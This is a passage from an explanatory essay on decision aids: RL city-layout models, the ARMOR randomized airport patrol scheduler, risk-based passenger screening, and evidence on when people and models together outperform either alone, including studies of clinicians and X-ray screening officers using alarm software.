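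Eight experienced planners then planned the two Beijing districts under the same requirements. The model beat all eight on both scores in both districts. In Dahongmen it beat the best planner by 13.6% on service and 15.4% on ecology. The researchers also had planners sketch the main centres and axes and let the model fill in the rest. After about two days of training, the model needed less than a second for work that took people 50 to 100 minutes.

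These scores show that the model is better at finding a layout that meets a given goal, but not that its plans are better places to live, because the researchers judged the model by the same formula they had used to train it on a million practice plans. A human planner may accept a lower score to provide something the formula omits. For example, the formula counts a school as accessible if it is near enough, even if it is full. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that most of their experiments ignored hundreds of practical rules, and that real planning has to deal with land ownership, segregation and gentrification.

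They also asked a hundred designers with postgraduate training to compare ten pairs of plans without knowing which came from the software. The votes are better evidence because the designers did not use the formula. Most pairs produced no clear preference, but the software's plan won two pairs, by 85 votes to 15 and 76 to 24. These wins count against the suspicion that the model had merely exploited its score. However, residents might have chosen differently from designers looking at drawings. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the work for the more modest claim that reinforcement learning has potential for generating layouts.

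### Adding residents' preferences

*AI Agent as Urban Planner* (2023) simulates disagreement over land use by using several learning agents to model stakeholders who reach a consensus. If the researchers supply the agents' preferences, the simulated consensus is weak evidence of what residents would accept.

In *Intelli-Planner* (2026), a language model recommends a use for each plot, based on a stated planning target and the current state of the plan. The researchers tested it on parts of Beijing, Chicago and Madrid with 34 to 57 plots to fill. A planner can describe the target in words, which is easier than writing a formula. But the reward still adds up several measures, which the researchers chose to weight equally.

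Work on school zones in San Francisco goes further by involving actual stakeholders. The program drafts boundaries, people react to them, and a language model turns their comments into constraints for the next draft. *Optimization Meets Participation* explains that this takes several rounds because often no map satisfies every constraint people would ideally like, so they have to choose which ones to relax. Boston's parents never had the chance to make that choice. The method also records each participant's preferences so a voting rule can combine them.

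The project has so far supported preliminary discussions in San Francisco, according to the University of Michigan, which hosted a talk on it. Someone still has to check that the constraint matches what the resident meant, since "close enough to walk" could become a limit of 500 metres or of two kilometres. A voting rule also counts only those who take part, so the families missing from Boston's protests could be missing here too.

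### Patrols against an opponent who watches

Residents who dislike a plan usually complain about it, whereas an attacker benefits from studying it quietly. Police at Los Angeles International Airport did not have enough officers to watch every road and terminal at all times. They used to alternate their vehicle checkpoints, so one that was active one day would be inactive the next. An attacker could learn that pattern by watching for a few days.

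In August 2007 the police began placing checkpoints using ARMOR, a program that draws up random but weighted schedules. They began using it for dog patrols that November. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. The police commit to a set of probabilities. The attacker may learn these, but can't know where the officers will be on a particular day.

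To see how the weighting works, suppose an airport has one patrol and two terminals, which the police value at 4 and 2. The police lose a terminal's full value if it is attacked while unguarded, and nothing if it is attacked while guarded. The game is zero-sum, meaning the attacker gains whatever the police lose. If the patrol covers Terminal 1 with probability c, it covers Terminal 2 with probability 1 − c. The expected loss is then 4(1 − c) from an attack on Terminal 1 and 2c from an attack on Terminal 2.

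The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the police do best when the two are equal:

4(1 − c) = 2c, which gives c = 2/3.

The patrol should therefore spend two thirds of its time at Terminal 1 and one third at Terminal 2. If both terminals had the same value v, the condition would be v(1 − c) = vc, and each would get half the time. The table compares this solution with three simpler plans for the terminals worth 4 and 2.

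| Patrol plan | Loss if Terminal 1 is the target | Loss if Terminal 2 is the target | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at Terminal 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Alternate days, known to the attacker | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Random, 1/2 each | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Random, 2/3 and 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Patrolling a terminal on alternate days gives it the same amount of cover as patrolling it on a random half of days, but an attacker who knows the alternating schedule can wait for a day when the terminal is unguarded.

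The real game was not zero-sum, because heavy traffic makes it harder to catch someone at a checkpoint, and even an attacker who is caught may gain from the publicity. The police also faced several kinds of attacker, from amateurs to well-financed groups, and settled on four types for the dog patrols. The model needed a probability for each type and both sides' payoffs for each combination of patrol and target. With several dog teams, the police had 784 possible deployments. The solver found the best probabilities for these deployments, with all four attacker types included, within 80 seconds.

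People supplied the judgements behind these payoffs, including how much damage an attack by each road would do, and the quality of the solution depends on their accuracy. In the small case, suppose that Terminal 2 is really worth 4 to both sides, but the police have entered 2. The solver will report as optimal a schedule that guards Terminal 2 a third of the time. The attacker will choose that terminal, and the expected loss will be 2.67, when equal cover would have reduced it to 2.

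Officers could override the schedule by requiring a checkpoint at a certain time, forbidding one, or asking for at least one within a group of time slots. Pita and colleagues thought this essential because officers might have intelligence about a particular road that the program lacked. But frequent overrides change the probabilities. If officers in the small case kept sending the patrol to Terminal 1 until it spent five sixths of its time there, the loss from an attack on Terminal 2 would rise from 1.33 to 1.67. ARMOR therefore warned officers when they required something it had given a very low probability or forbade something it had given a high one, but left the final decision to them. Officers also disliked an early version that planned the dog patrols in great detail, and preferred a looser schedule that let them respond to events.

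### What a quiet airport proves

Pita and colleagues evaluated ARMOR in three ways. One was to compare it in simulations with a schedule that gave every option the same probability. Three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR did better than six teams assigned with equal probability, scoring 1.37 against −1.47 on a sample Friday. As with the Beijing layouts, the scores came from the same payoffs that the solver had maximised, so the comparison shows how well ARMOR solved the problem it was given. The police had also not been using the equal-probability method.

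They then looked at the schedules. The police used one checkpoint less than 5% of the time in the first week and about 24% in the second. The pattern did vary, but this doesn't show that it stopped anyone. Finally, the police said they were pleased with the system, which saved them the work of drawing up schedules. Officers had made several arrests at checkpoints ARMOR scheduled, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. Pita and colleagues caution that this was not a controlled experiment, and the old schedule might have caught the same cars.

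Attacks are so rare that their absence would prove little about whether a patrol system works. Suppose an airport has a 5% chance of an attack each year, or about one every 20 years. The chance of ten years without an attack would be 60% with a useless system and 78% with one that halved the risk, so ten quiet years would be only 1.3 times as likely with the better system. The patrols may also have diverted an attacker to a less well guarded target, which would benefit the airport but perhaps not the public. Sending testers who pose as attackers, or randomly assigning weeks to the old and new schedules, would provide stronger evidence in much less time.

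### Where to spend scrutiny on passengers

Airports ration their scrutiny of passengers, as well as of roads and terminals. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs a programme called PreCheck, in which travellers provide background information in exchange for faster screening. The programme is based on risk-based screening, which puts more effort into checking the people and bags that carry more risk. Someone has to decide what counts as risk, which data may be used to estimate it and how lightly to screen travellers rated as low risk.

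Jacobson (2026), in *Bigger isn't always better when it comes to airport security*, applies the idea to new machines. The TSA is installing computed tomography scanners, which produce three-dimensional images of bags and can find threats that older X-ray machines may miss, such as liquid explosives. They cost up to $800,000 each, compared with up to $65,000 for an older machine, and work more slowly. Jacobson, who contributed to the design of PreCheck, would use them only in the standard lanes and spend the savings on enrolling more people in PreCheck, perhaps by making it free.

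His argument depends, as he says himself, on whether PreCheck passengers can go through the older machines without any loss of security. The Los Angeles patrols suggest a reason to doubt this, since a lane with lighter checks is like the terminal with less cover, and an attacker with a clean record could enrol to use it. The programme remains safe only if the background check is hard for such an attacker to pass, or if enough random searches continue in the faster lane.

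Another objection is that risk-based screening burdens some groups more than others. If an airport can closely search 10,000 of 100,000 passengers, random selection gives everyone a 10% chance of being searched. If a risk score instead assigns half of the searches to a group that makes up a tenth of the passengers, members of that group have a 50% chance and everyone else has about a 5.6% chance. Since almost nobody in either group is an attacker, nearly all of the extra searches fall on harmless people. This can happen even if the score never uses ethnicity or religion, because travel history, nationality or a sparse official record may be closely correlated with them.

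Defenders of PreCheck can reply that it is voluntary and that passengers who don't enrol just get the standard search. That is a reasonable answer for people who could join but prefer not to, and a weaker one for people the agency turns down or who lack the records it requires. Free enrolment would not remove either obstacle. Choosing passengers for closer searches at random would spread the burden evenly, but it would mean more searches of people the agency has already vetted.

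## When a person and a model together beat either alone

Even when people have set the question well, an organisation still has to decide whether someone should review the model's answers. One reason for a review is *complementarity*, which means that a person and a model together do better than either alone, as they did in the peptide trial. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, which requires the team's loss, a measure of its errors, to be strictly lower than both the person's and the model's.

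A person doing better with a model than without it is a weaker result than the two together beating either alone. Suppose a doctor makes the right diagnosis in 70% of cases alone and in 80% with a model's help. If the model alone is right in 85% of cases, the doctor's review lowers its accuracy by five points. A hospital that is free to let the model decide would be paying for that loss, but one legally required to have a doctor decide would still have a good reason to buy the model, because it raises the doctor's accuracy from 70% to 80%.

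### When overriding helps

Take a person who sees each of the model's answers and either accepts it or replaces it. Let a be the model's accuracy, w the share of its right answers that the person replaces with wrong ones, and c the share of its wrong answers that the person puts right. The final answer is right if the model was right and the person left it alone, which happens in a(1 − w) of all cases, or if the model was wrong and the person corrected it, which happens in (1 − a)c. Adding these gives

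joint accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c.

This is higher than a only if

(1 − a)c > aw.

In other words, the person must correct more errors than they introduce. Complementarity also requires the pair to beat the person alone, which this inequality does not test.

Suppose the model is right in 90% of cases and the person overrides 5% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, the person replaces 45 of the 900 right answers with wrong ones. The review therefore raises accuracy only if the person also corrects more than 45 of the model's 100 errors. A person who corrected 40 would lower accuracy from 90% to 89.5%.

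If the model is right in 99% of cases and the person still corrects 45% of its errors, the person makes an average of 4.5 corrections per 1,000 cases. The two together then beat the model alone only if the person spoils fewer than 4.5 of the 990 right answers on average, so w must be below about 0.0045. The table gives the break-even point for several models, with c fixed at 0.45.

| Model accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Mistaken overrides the person can afford |
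|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 135 | 1 in 5 right answers |
| 80% | 200 | 90 | 1 in 9 |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 1 in 20 |
| 95% | 50 | 22.5 | 1 in 42 |
| 99% | 10 | 4.5 | 1 in 220 |

When a model is better, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. The table may even overstate the reviewer's performance, because a very good model's remaining errors are often in hard cases, where people are likely to do badly too.

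Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version of this condition. They also apply it to seven sets of medical decisions in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a model's answer and then made a final diagnosis. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts for two of these sets.

| | Knee MRI scans | Colorectal endoscopy |
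|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| Model alone | 80% | 73% |
| Together | 77% | 80% |
| Model's errors put right | 203 of 306 (66%) | 1,199 of 2,865 (42%) |
| Model's right answers lost | 249 of 1,242 (20%) | 424 of 7,715 (5%) |

The radiologists reading knee scans corrected a larger share of the model's errors than the endoscopists did, but they ended up less accurate than the model because they also rejected 20% of its right answers. Their corrections would have made up for rejecting about 16%. The endoscopists had a weaker model, which left them more errors to correct, and they seldom rejected a right answer.

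In three of the seven sets, the clinicians alone were more accurate than the model, and the pair beat both. In the other four, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, and the pair did worse than the model. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it. The knee scans don't fit that explanation well. The radiologists corrected two thirds of the model's errors, and their problem was trusting it too little. In 238 of the 249 lost cases, they had started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it after seeing the right one. The knee study used a simulated model, though, and radiologists might respond differently to a product they know.

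### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest survey of experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

To combine results on different scales, they used *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points below the comparison.

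On average, the person and the AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than the person alone (g = 0.64). The gain over the person alone may be overestimated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish such gains more readily than failures. They found no such signs in the comparison with the better of the two.

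Two differences between the experiments mattered a lot.

| Experiments | g against the better of the two | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The estimated gain for creative tasks comes from 34 results and could be zero, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a text or making an image involves both insight and routine work, so the person and the AI can each do the parts they are better at. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

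Whether the person or the AI was better alone made an even bigger difference. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong, which fits the seven medical studies.

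The average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their g was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the task this way works better.

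### Feedback and newer models

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the meta-analysis makes complementarity look rarer than it has to be. They checked whether participants in its 74 papers had any chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

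With such feedback the average g was 0.12, and without it −0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger in experiments where the AI also explained its answers, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. That is plausible, but the 0.30 comes from only 24 results, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways. Many jobs also give one-sided feedback. An airport officer who opens a flagged bag learns at once whether the alarm was real, but usually does not find out about a knife in a bag that raised no alarm.

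Large language models are much stronger than most of the systems in the meta-analysis, but experiments with them mostly show the same pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

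This was a large gain over physicians alone, but the model alone did better still. The published counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians ended up wrong in 67 of the decisions the model got right, and right in only 31 of the 92 it got wrong.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) reports a randomised study in which 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real consultations. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out useful recommendations from the assistant. If they had included all of these, their plans would have outscored both the ones they submitted and the assistant as they had used it. Writing a plan is open-ended, so their shortfall against the models counts against expecting complementarity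 from creative work in general. However, the automatic grader often marked a step as missing if a plan only implied it, which may have lowered busy physicians' scores more than those of models that write everything out.

Changing whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first doesn't seem to be enough for the pair to beat the AI alone. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians' diagnostic scores rose by 9.9 points when the AI went first and by 6.8 points when the clinicians did, but the gap between the two gains could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of such trials, reports that the pairs still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

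*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer success. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop. People who saw recommendations from a standard ordering algorithm and a language model scored 0.534 on average. The language model scored 0.482 when it used the algorithm without a person, and people with only the algorithm scored 0.466. The person and language model together beat the better alternative by about 10%. People with no algorithm would probably have scored below 0.466, so the choice of baseline is unlikely to explain the gain.

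Participants helped partly by noticing facts that the software had missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as on their way and so ordered too little. The language model sometimes made the same mistake, and participants then ordered more than it recommended. They had to be involved in each decision to help in this way. When they could only give the language model general guidance every four rounds, the average score fell to 0.464.

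People and models that make different mistakes don't necessarily do better together. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting false statements and unsafe plans. People and models often erred on different items, so choosing the better answer each time would have been much more accurate than relying on either alone. But people who saw the model's suggestions corrected fewer of its errors than people who worked without them.

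### The case for taking the person out

The argument for leaving decisions to formulas is much older than machine learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas predict better when both have the relevant data. One early use of such formulas was to predict which prisoners would do well on parole. Grove and Meehl later contrasted formal methods, such as an equation or an actuarial table, with conclusions reached informally, "in the head".

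Experts have rarely been more accurate than formulas in these comparisons. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5% of 136 studies. Many of the other studies were close to ties, so experts did not always lose, but a tie still favours the formula if it is cheaper and faster.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein give one of the main reasons in *Noise* (2021). Two people given the same case often reach different judgements, and the same person may judge it differently on another day. The Novartis chemists showed both kinds of inconsistency when they compared molecules. A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same data.

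Inconsistency does harm even when the errors cancel out on average. For numerical judgements, the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures the scatter. Suppose a formula overestimates the length of every building project by exactly three weeks. Its average squared error is 9. A planner whose errors average zero but have a standard deviation of five weeks has a larger average squared error, 25.

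The same problem affects overrides. If a model is right in 90% of cases and a person overrides it at random, nine out of ten of those overrides will reject a right answer.

Consistency also has a drawback, because a flawed formula repeats its error in every case, whereas the errors of many different people partly cancel out. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's result also requires a small set of possible outcomes and data that a machine can read. Predicting whether a bag contains a knife meets both conditions, but deciding which of several drug projects to fund next year may meet neither.

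### Broken legs

Meehl himself described the best reason for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Even if the formula is accurate for ordinary evenings, they should ignore it because they have private information, in this case a decisive fact that the formula doesn't use.

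The lost orders in the stock game were broken legs in this sense. A city planner who knows that a bridge is about to close has the same kind of advantage over a traffic model trained on last year's journeys. Such cases are a good reply to the statistical argument, because comparisons in which the expert and the formula have the same data are weak evidence of how an expert who knows more would perform.

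Meehl worried that people see broken legs, or decisive facts that the model lacks, too often. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of its 100 errors are due to broken legs that the reviewer can see. If the reviewer overrides only those 20, accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If the reviewer also imagines broken legs in 36 of the 900 cases that the model got right, and overrides those too, accuracy falls to 88.4%. Having real information that the model lacks is therefore not enough to justify giving reviewers a general power to override it. An organisation can find out whether its reviewers do more good than harm by recording each override, the reason for it and the eventual outcome.

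Information that only the reviewer had may also become available to the model. If the city enters planned closures in a database, a model can use them, and language models can process written notes that older formulas couldn't use. The case for a reviewer is strongest where new kinds of exceptions appear faster than anyone records them.

Accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. When the model is right in 99% of cases, a reviewer who corrects 45% of its errors and spoils 2% of its right answers makes about 4.5 corrections and 20 mistaken overrides per 1,000 cases. The review is still worthwhile if a correction prevents more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a mistaken override causes, before counting the reviewer's time.

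### Sending only some cases to a person

Instead of reviewing every answer, an organisation can use *deferral*, a rule that sends some cases to a person and lets the model settle the rest. For a case with recorded features x, the rule is to send it to a person if

L_H(x) + k < L_M(x),

where L_H(x) is the expected loss if the person decides, L_M(x) is the expected loss if the model decides, and k is the cost of the review. In the invented examples below, any error costs 100 and a review costs 5.

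| Case | Chance that the model errs | Chance that the person errs | Model's expected loss | Person's expected loss plus review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 1% | 3 | 6 | Model |
| B | 20% | 10% | 20 | 15 | Person |
| C | 20% | 18% | 20 | 23 | Model |

In case A, the person is more accurate than the model, but not by enough to justify the review. The model is equally unsure about B and C, but only B should go to a person, because people find C almost as hard as the model does. A rule based only on the model's confidence would treat B and C the same.

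Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a simple confidence rule for dividing work between people and a model. The task was to classify 1,918 sentences written by another AI as accurate or inaccurate. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common answer. They sent the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower to people and used the majority vote of several raters for each.

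On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Over the whole set, the model was clearly better than people, with 87.7% right against 80.6%, but the combination beat both with 89.3%. When people also saw search results and quotations that the model had found, but not its verdict, the combination reached 91.3%.

The gain from 87.7% to 89.3% amounts to about 30 more correct answers. It took roughly 1,500 human ratings, at an average of 5.5 per sentence, or about 50 ratings for each extra correct answer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong answer is. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain would probably be smaller on new sentences. When Shi and colleagues fitted similar rules on some items and tested them on others, the rules improved little on average on the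 person or the model alone, whichever was better.

To apply the deferral rule properly, an organisation needs to know how likely the model is to be wrong in each kind of case. The model's confidence score helps only if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The organisation also needs to know how often people err on the deferred cases. These are usually harder than average, so people's overall accuracy is a poor substitute. Finally, the organisation needs to put a value on each kind of error and on the review, including the delay.

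These figures change over time. In the fact-checking study, raters improved with practice until the search results no longer helped them, and assistance that steered them more strongly toward an answer began to hurt their performance. A new version of the model or a different mix of cases can also make an old threshold wrong.

Deferral protects most of the model's right answers from mistaken overrides, because nobody reviews the cases it keeps. But this also means nobody will notice when a fact missing from the model's data makes its answer wrong, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The formula's confidence is the same on the evening after the accident as on any other, so the accident doesn't cause the deferral rule to send that evening's prediction to a person. An organisation can let staff take such cases back from the model, but it has to make sure they correct more answers than they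 spoil.

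## Checking alarms at the airport checkpoint

A deferral rule works only if people do well on the cases it sends them. Airport security offers unusually direct evidence on this, because psychologists have tested hundreds of working officers on realistic X-ray images with simulated alarms.

### From the belt to the search table

A computed tomography (CT) scanner builds a three-dimensional image of a bag from X-rays taken at many angles, and an algorithm draws a frame around anything suspicious. An officer looks at the result on a monitor and either clears the bag or sends it to *secondary search*, where a colleague opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. Many airports allow 15 seconds for this on-screen decision, according to *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). European rules require a break of at least ten minutes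 after about 20 minutes of viewing.

An alarm can go through two checks, a quick and uncertain one on the screen and a slower, more reliable one at the search table. An airport can also skip the screen check and search every flagged bag. *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Swiss research centre CASRA, reports that most countries with explosives detection do this. Other countries let the officer dismiss alarms on screen, which reduces the number of searches.

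The alarms come from two kinds of software. *Explosives detection* flags suspicious material but not guns or knives. *Automated prohibited-item detection* flags objects such as weapons. It arrived later, and *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) described it as still under test at airports. Where a scanner has only explosives detection, a bag that sets off no alarm may still contain a knife, so the officer has to search the whole image for one.

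Huegli and colleagues report that explosives detectors on older machines, which X-ray a bag from a few fixed angles, have hit rates of 75% to 90% and false alarm rates of 6% to 20%. They expect CT scanners to bring the false alarm rate below 5%, though they base this on what airports and manufacturers have told them.

### One real threat in 557 alarms

Suppose 1,000,000 bags pass through a checkpoint and 100 of them hold a threat. The software has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. These figures are invented, as in the opening example of 100,000 bags, but threats are ten times rarer here.

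| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag with a threat | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless bag | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,085 | 949,915 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms are real, or about one in 557. Still, a bag that triggers an alarm is about 18 times more likely to contain a threat than a bag picked at random, for which the chance is one in 10,000. If a bag triggers no alarm, the chance falls to about one in 95,000.

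An officer who views 1,000 of these images in a shift will see about 50 alarms, and will typically work 11 shifts before an alarm is real. By then the officer will have learned to expect every alarm to be false. People who have seen many false alarms start to ignore the true ones, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*.

The officer is right that any given alarm is almost certainly false, but a search is still worthwhile if missing the threat would do more than 557 times as much harm as the search does. A bomb on an aircraft easily meets that condition when the search takes a few minutes, but a small penknife may not. The airport can decide this in advance for each kind of item, whereas an officer who has a long queue and has seen a decade of false alarms is unlikely to judge it well for every bag.

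### Missing what is rarely there

Officers would miss some threats even without software, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues varied how often targets appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports the same fourfold rise in misses for simulated baggage and adds that the effect also occurs in trained security officers.

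Part of the explanation is that people search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports that they look at fewer objects in each image and clear it sooner. An officer who gives up early is still nearly always right, because so few images contain a target. People also become less willing to report a target, so false alarms fall along with hits.

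Real threats are rarer than the targets in these experiments. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of bags with a target well below 1%. A laboratory could hardly reproduce a rate of one in 10,000, because showing an officer 20 threats would take 200,000 images.

The effect has also proved hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers working together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that detection of rare targets improved only when the group interrupted the work with bursts of images in which targets were common and searchers were told whether they were right. These bursts also increased false alarms. Other researchers have shown searchers which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, but this did not help.

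### Officers with an unreliable detector

Software that marks suspicious spots should help people find rare targets because, unlike them, it isn't affected by boredom. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli (also spelled Huegli), Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 officers on a simulated checkpoint task with three simulated explosives detectors. The table lists the rates CASRA gives for this experiment and the d′ values calculated from them.

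| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Share of alarms that were real | Share of alarms officers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those then in use | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Higher alarm threshold | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32% |

The measure d′ ("d prime") expresses how well a detector separates threats from harmless bags, wherever its alarm threshold lies:

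d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, counted in standard deviations. For the detector with 86% hits and 20% false alarms, this gives 1.08 − (−0.84) = 1.92. The one with 60% and 5% comes out almost the same, so it is an equally good detector that needs stronger evidence before it raises an alarm.

Officers followed alarms about as often as the alarms were right, which wastes much of the detector's value. If 30% of alarms are real, an officer who follows all of them catches every flagged threat, while one who follows a random 30% catches only 30% of them. The officers did better than chance because they followed true alarms more often than false ones. But with the detector that had a 20% false alarm rate, they still dismissed about half of the true alarms on the harder explosives.

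The officers did well on bombs they had learned to recognise in training. With any of the three detectors, officers and software together found 79% to 88% of these bombs, even when the software alone found 21%. Because the officers were already good at finding them, a better detector added little. The officers also cleared most of the false alarms, so the joint false alarm rate was similar with all three detectors.

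The shares of real alarms in the table imply that nearly a tenth of the images contained explosives. If officers at a real checkpoint also followed alarms only as often as alarms were right, they would dismiss almost all of them when only one in 557 was real. Nobody has tested this, and it is probably too pessimistic, since officers can recognise some threats themselves. Hügli and colleagues recommend clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than half of the alarms are real, and CASRA specifies that every flagged bag should be sent to search. Threats are so rare in practice that this advice applies to almost any checkpoint.

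In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018), Hättenschwiler and colleagues had officers work without an aid, with an aid whose alarms they could dismiss, or with software that sent flagged bags straight to search. Sending flagged bags straight to search gave the best detection, with slightly more false alarms. Officers with less than a year's experience gained a lot from the software.

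### When the software misses the bomb

An aid with a good hit rate can create the opposite problem, because officers may stop looking closely at images it has not marked. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, measured both problems in one experiment. They analysed results from 98 officers, each of whom viewed 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. Some officers had no aid. The others had one that marked 12 of the 16 bombs, with a false alarm rate of 9%, and viewed either an easier or a harder set of images.

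On the easier images, officers with the aid found more bombs than officers without it. But on both the easier and the harder images, they found fewer bombs than the aid had marked, because they dismissed 42% of its true alarms on the easier images and 54% on the harder ones. They also missed 60% of the unmarked bombs on the easier images and 82% on the harder ones.

The calculation for overrides applies here too. On the easier images, the aid's hit rate was 75%. Officers dismissed 42% of those hits, which lowered the rate by 31.5 percentage points, and found 40% of the bombs the aid missed, which raised it by 10 points. The joint hit rate was therefore about 54%. The next table compares this with a rule that every alarm leads to a search while officers still view the unmarked images. The rows after the first two are calculated from the published rates, assuming that a search always finds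 the bomb and that officers look at unmarked images as carefully as before.

| | Easier images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that officers followed | 58% | 46% |
| Unmarked bombs that officers found | 40% | 18% |
| Joint hit rate, officers may dismiss alarms | 54% | 39% |
| Joint hit rate, every alarm leads to a search | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless bags searched, officers may dismiss alarms | 9% | 3% |
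| Harmless bags searched, every alarm leads to a search | 17% | 12% |

The rule would find far more bombs, but it would also lead to about twice as many searches of harmless bags in one case and more than three times as many in the other. Whether an airport can handle the extra searches depends mainly on the false alarm rate. CASRA calls searching 20% of all bags impractical, but cites computer simulations in which checkpoints could handle alarms on 5% of bags without extra staff.

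These results would have been hard to predict from the aid's overall accuracy. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a rule of thumb that an aid may leave people worse off than no aid if its reliability is below 70% to 75%. The 2022 aid was right for 90% of images, well above that range.

Officers did much better in an experiment that Huegli and colleagues published in 2025. The final sample had 99 officers, and the aid again marked 75% of the bombs. Officers found between 90% and 93% of all bombs, depending on the group. To reach 90%, they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked bombs, even if they followed every true alarm. The bombs were of a kind that trained officers recognise well, which probably explains most of the difference from 2022, because officers can make up for the software's misses when they could have done the task alone.

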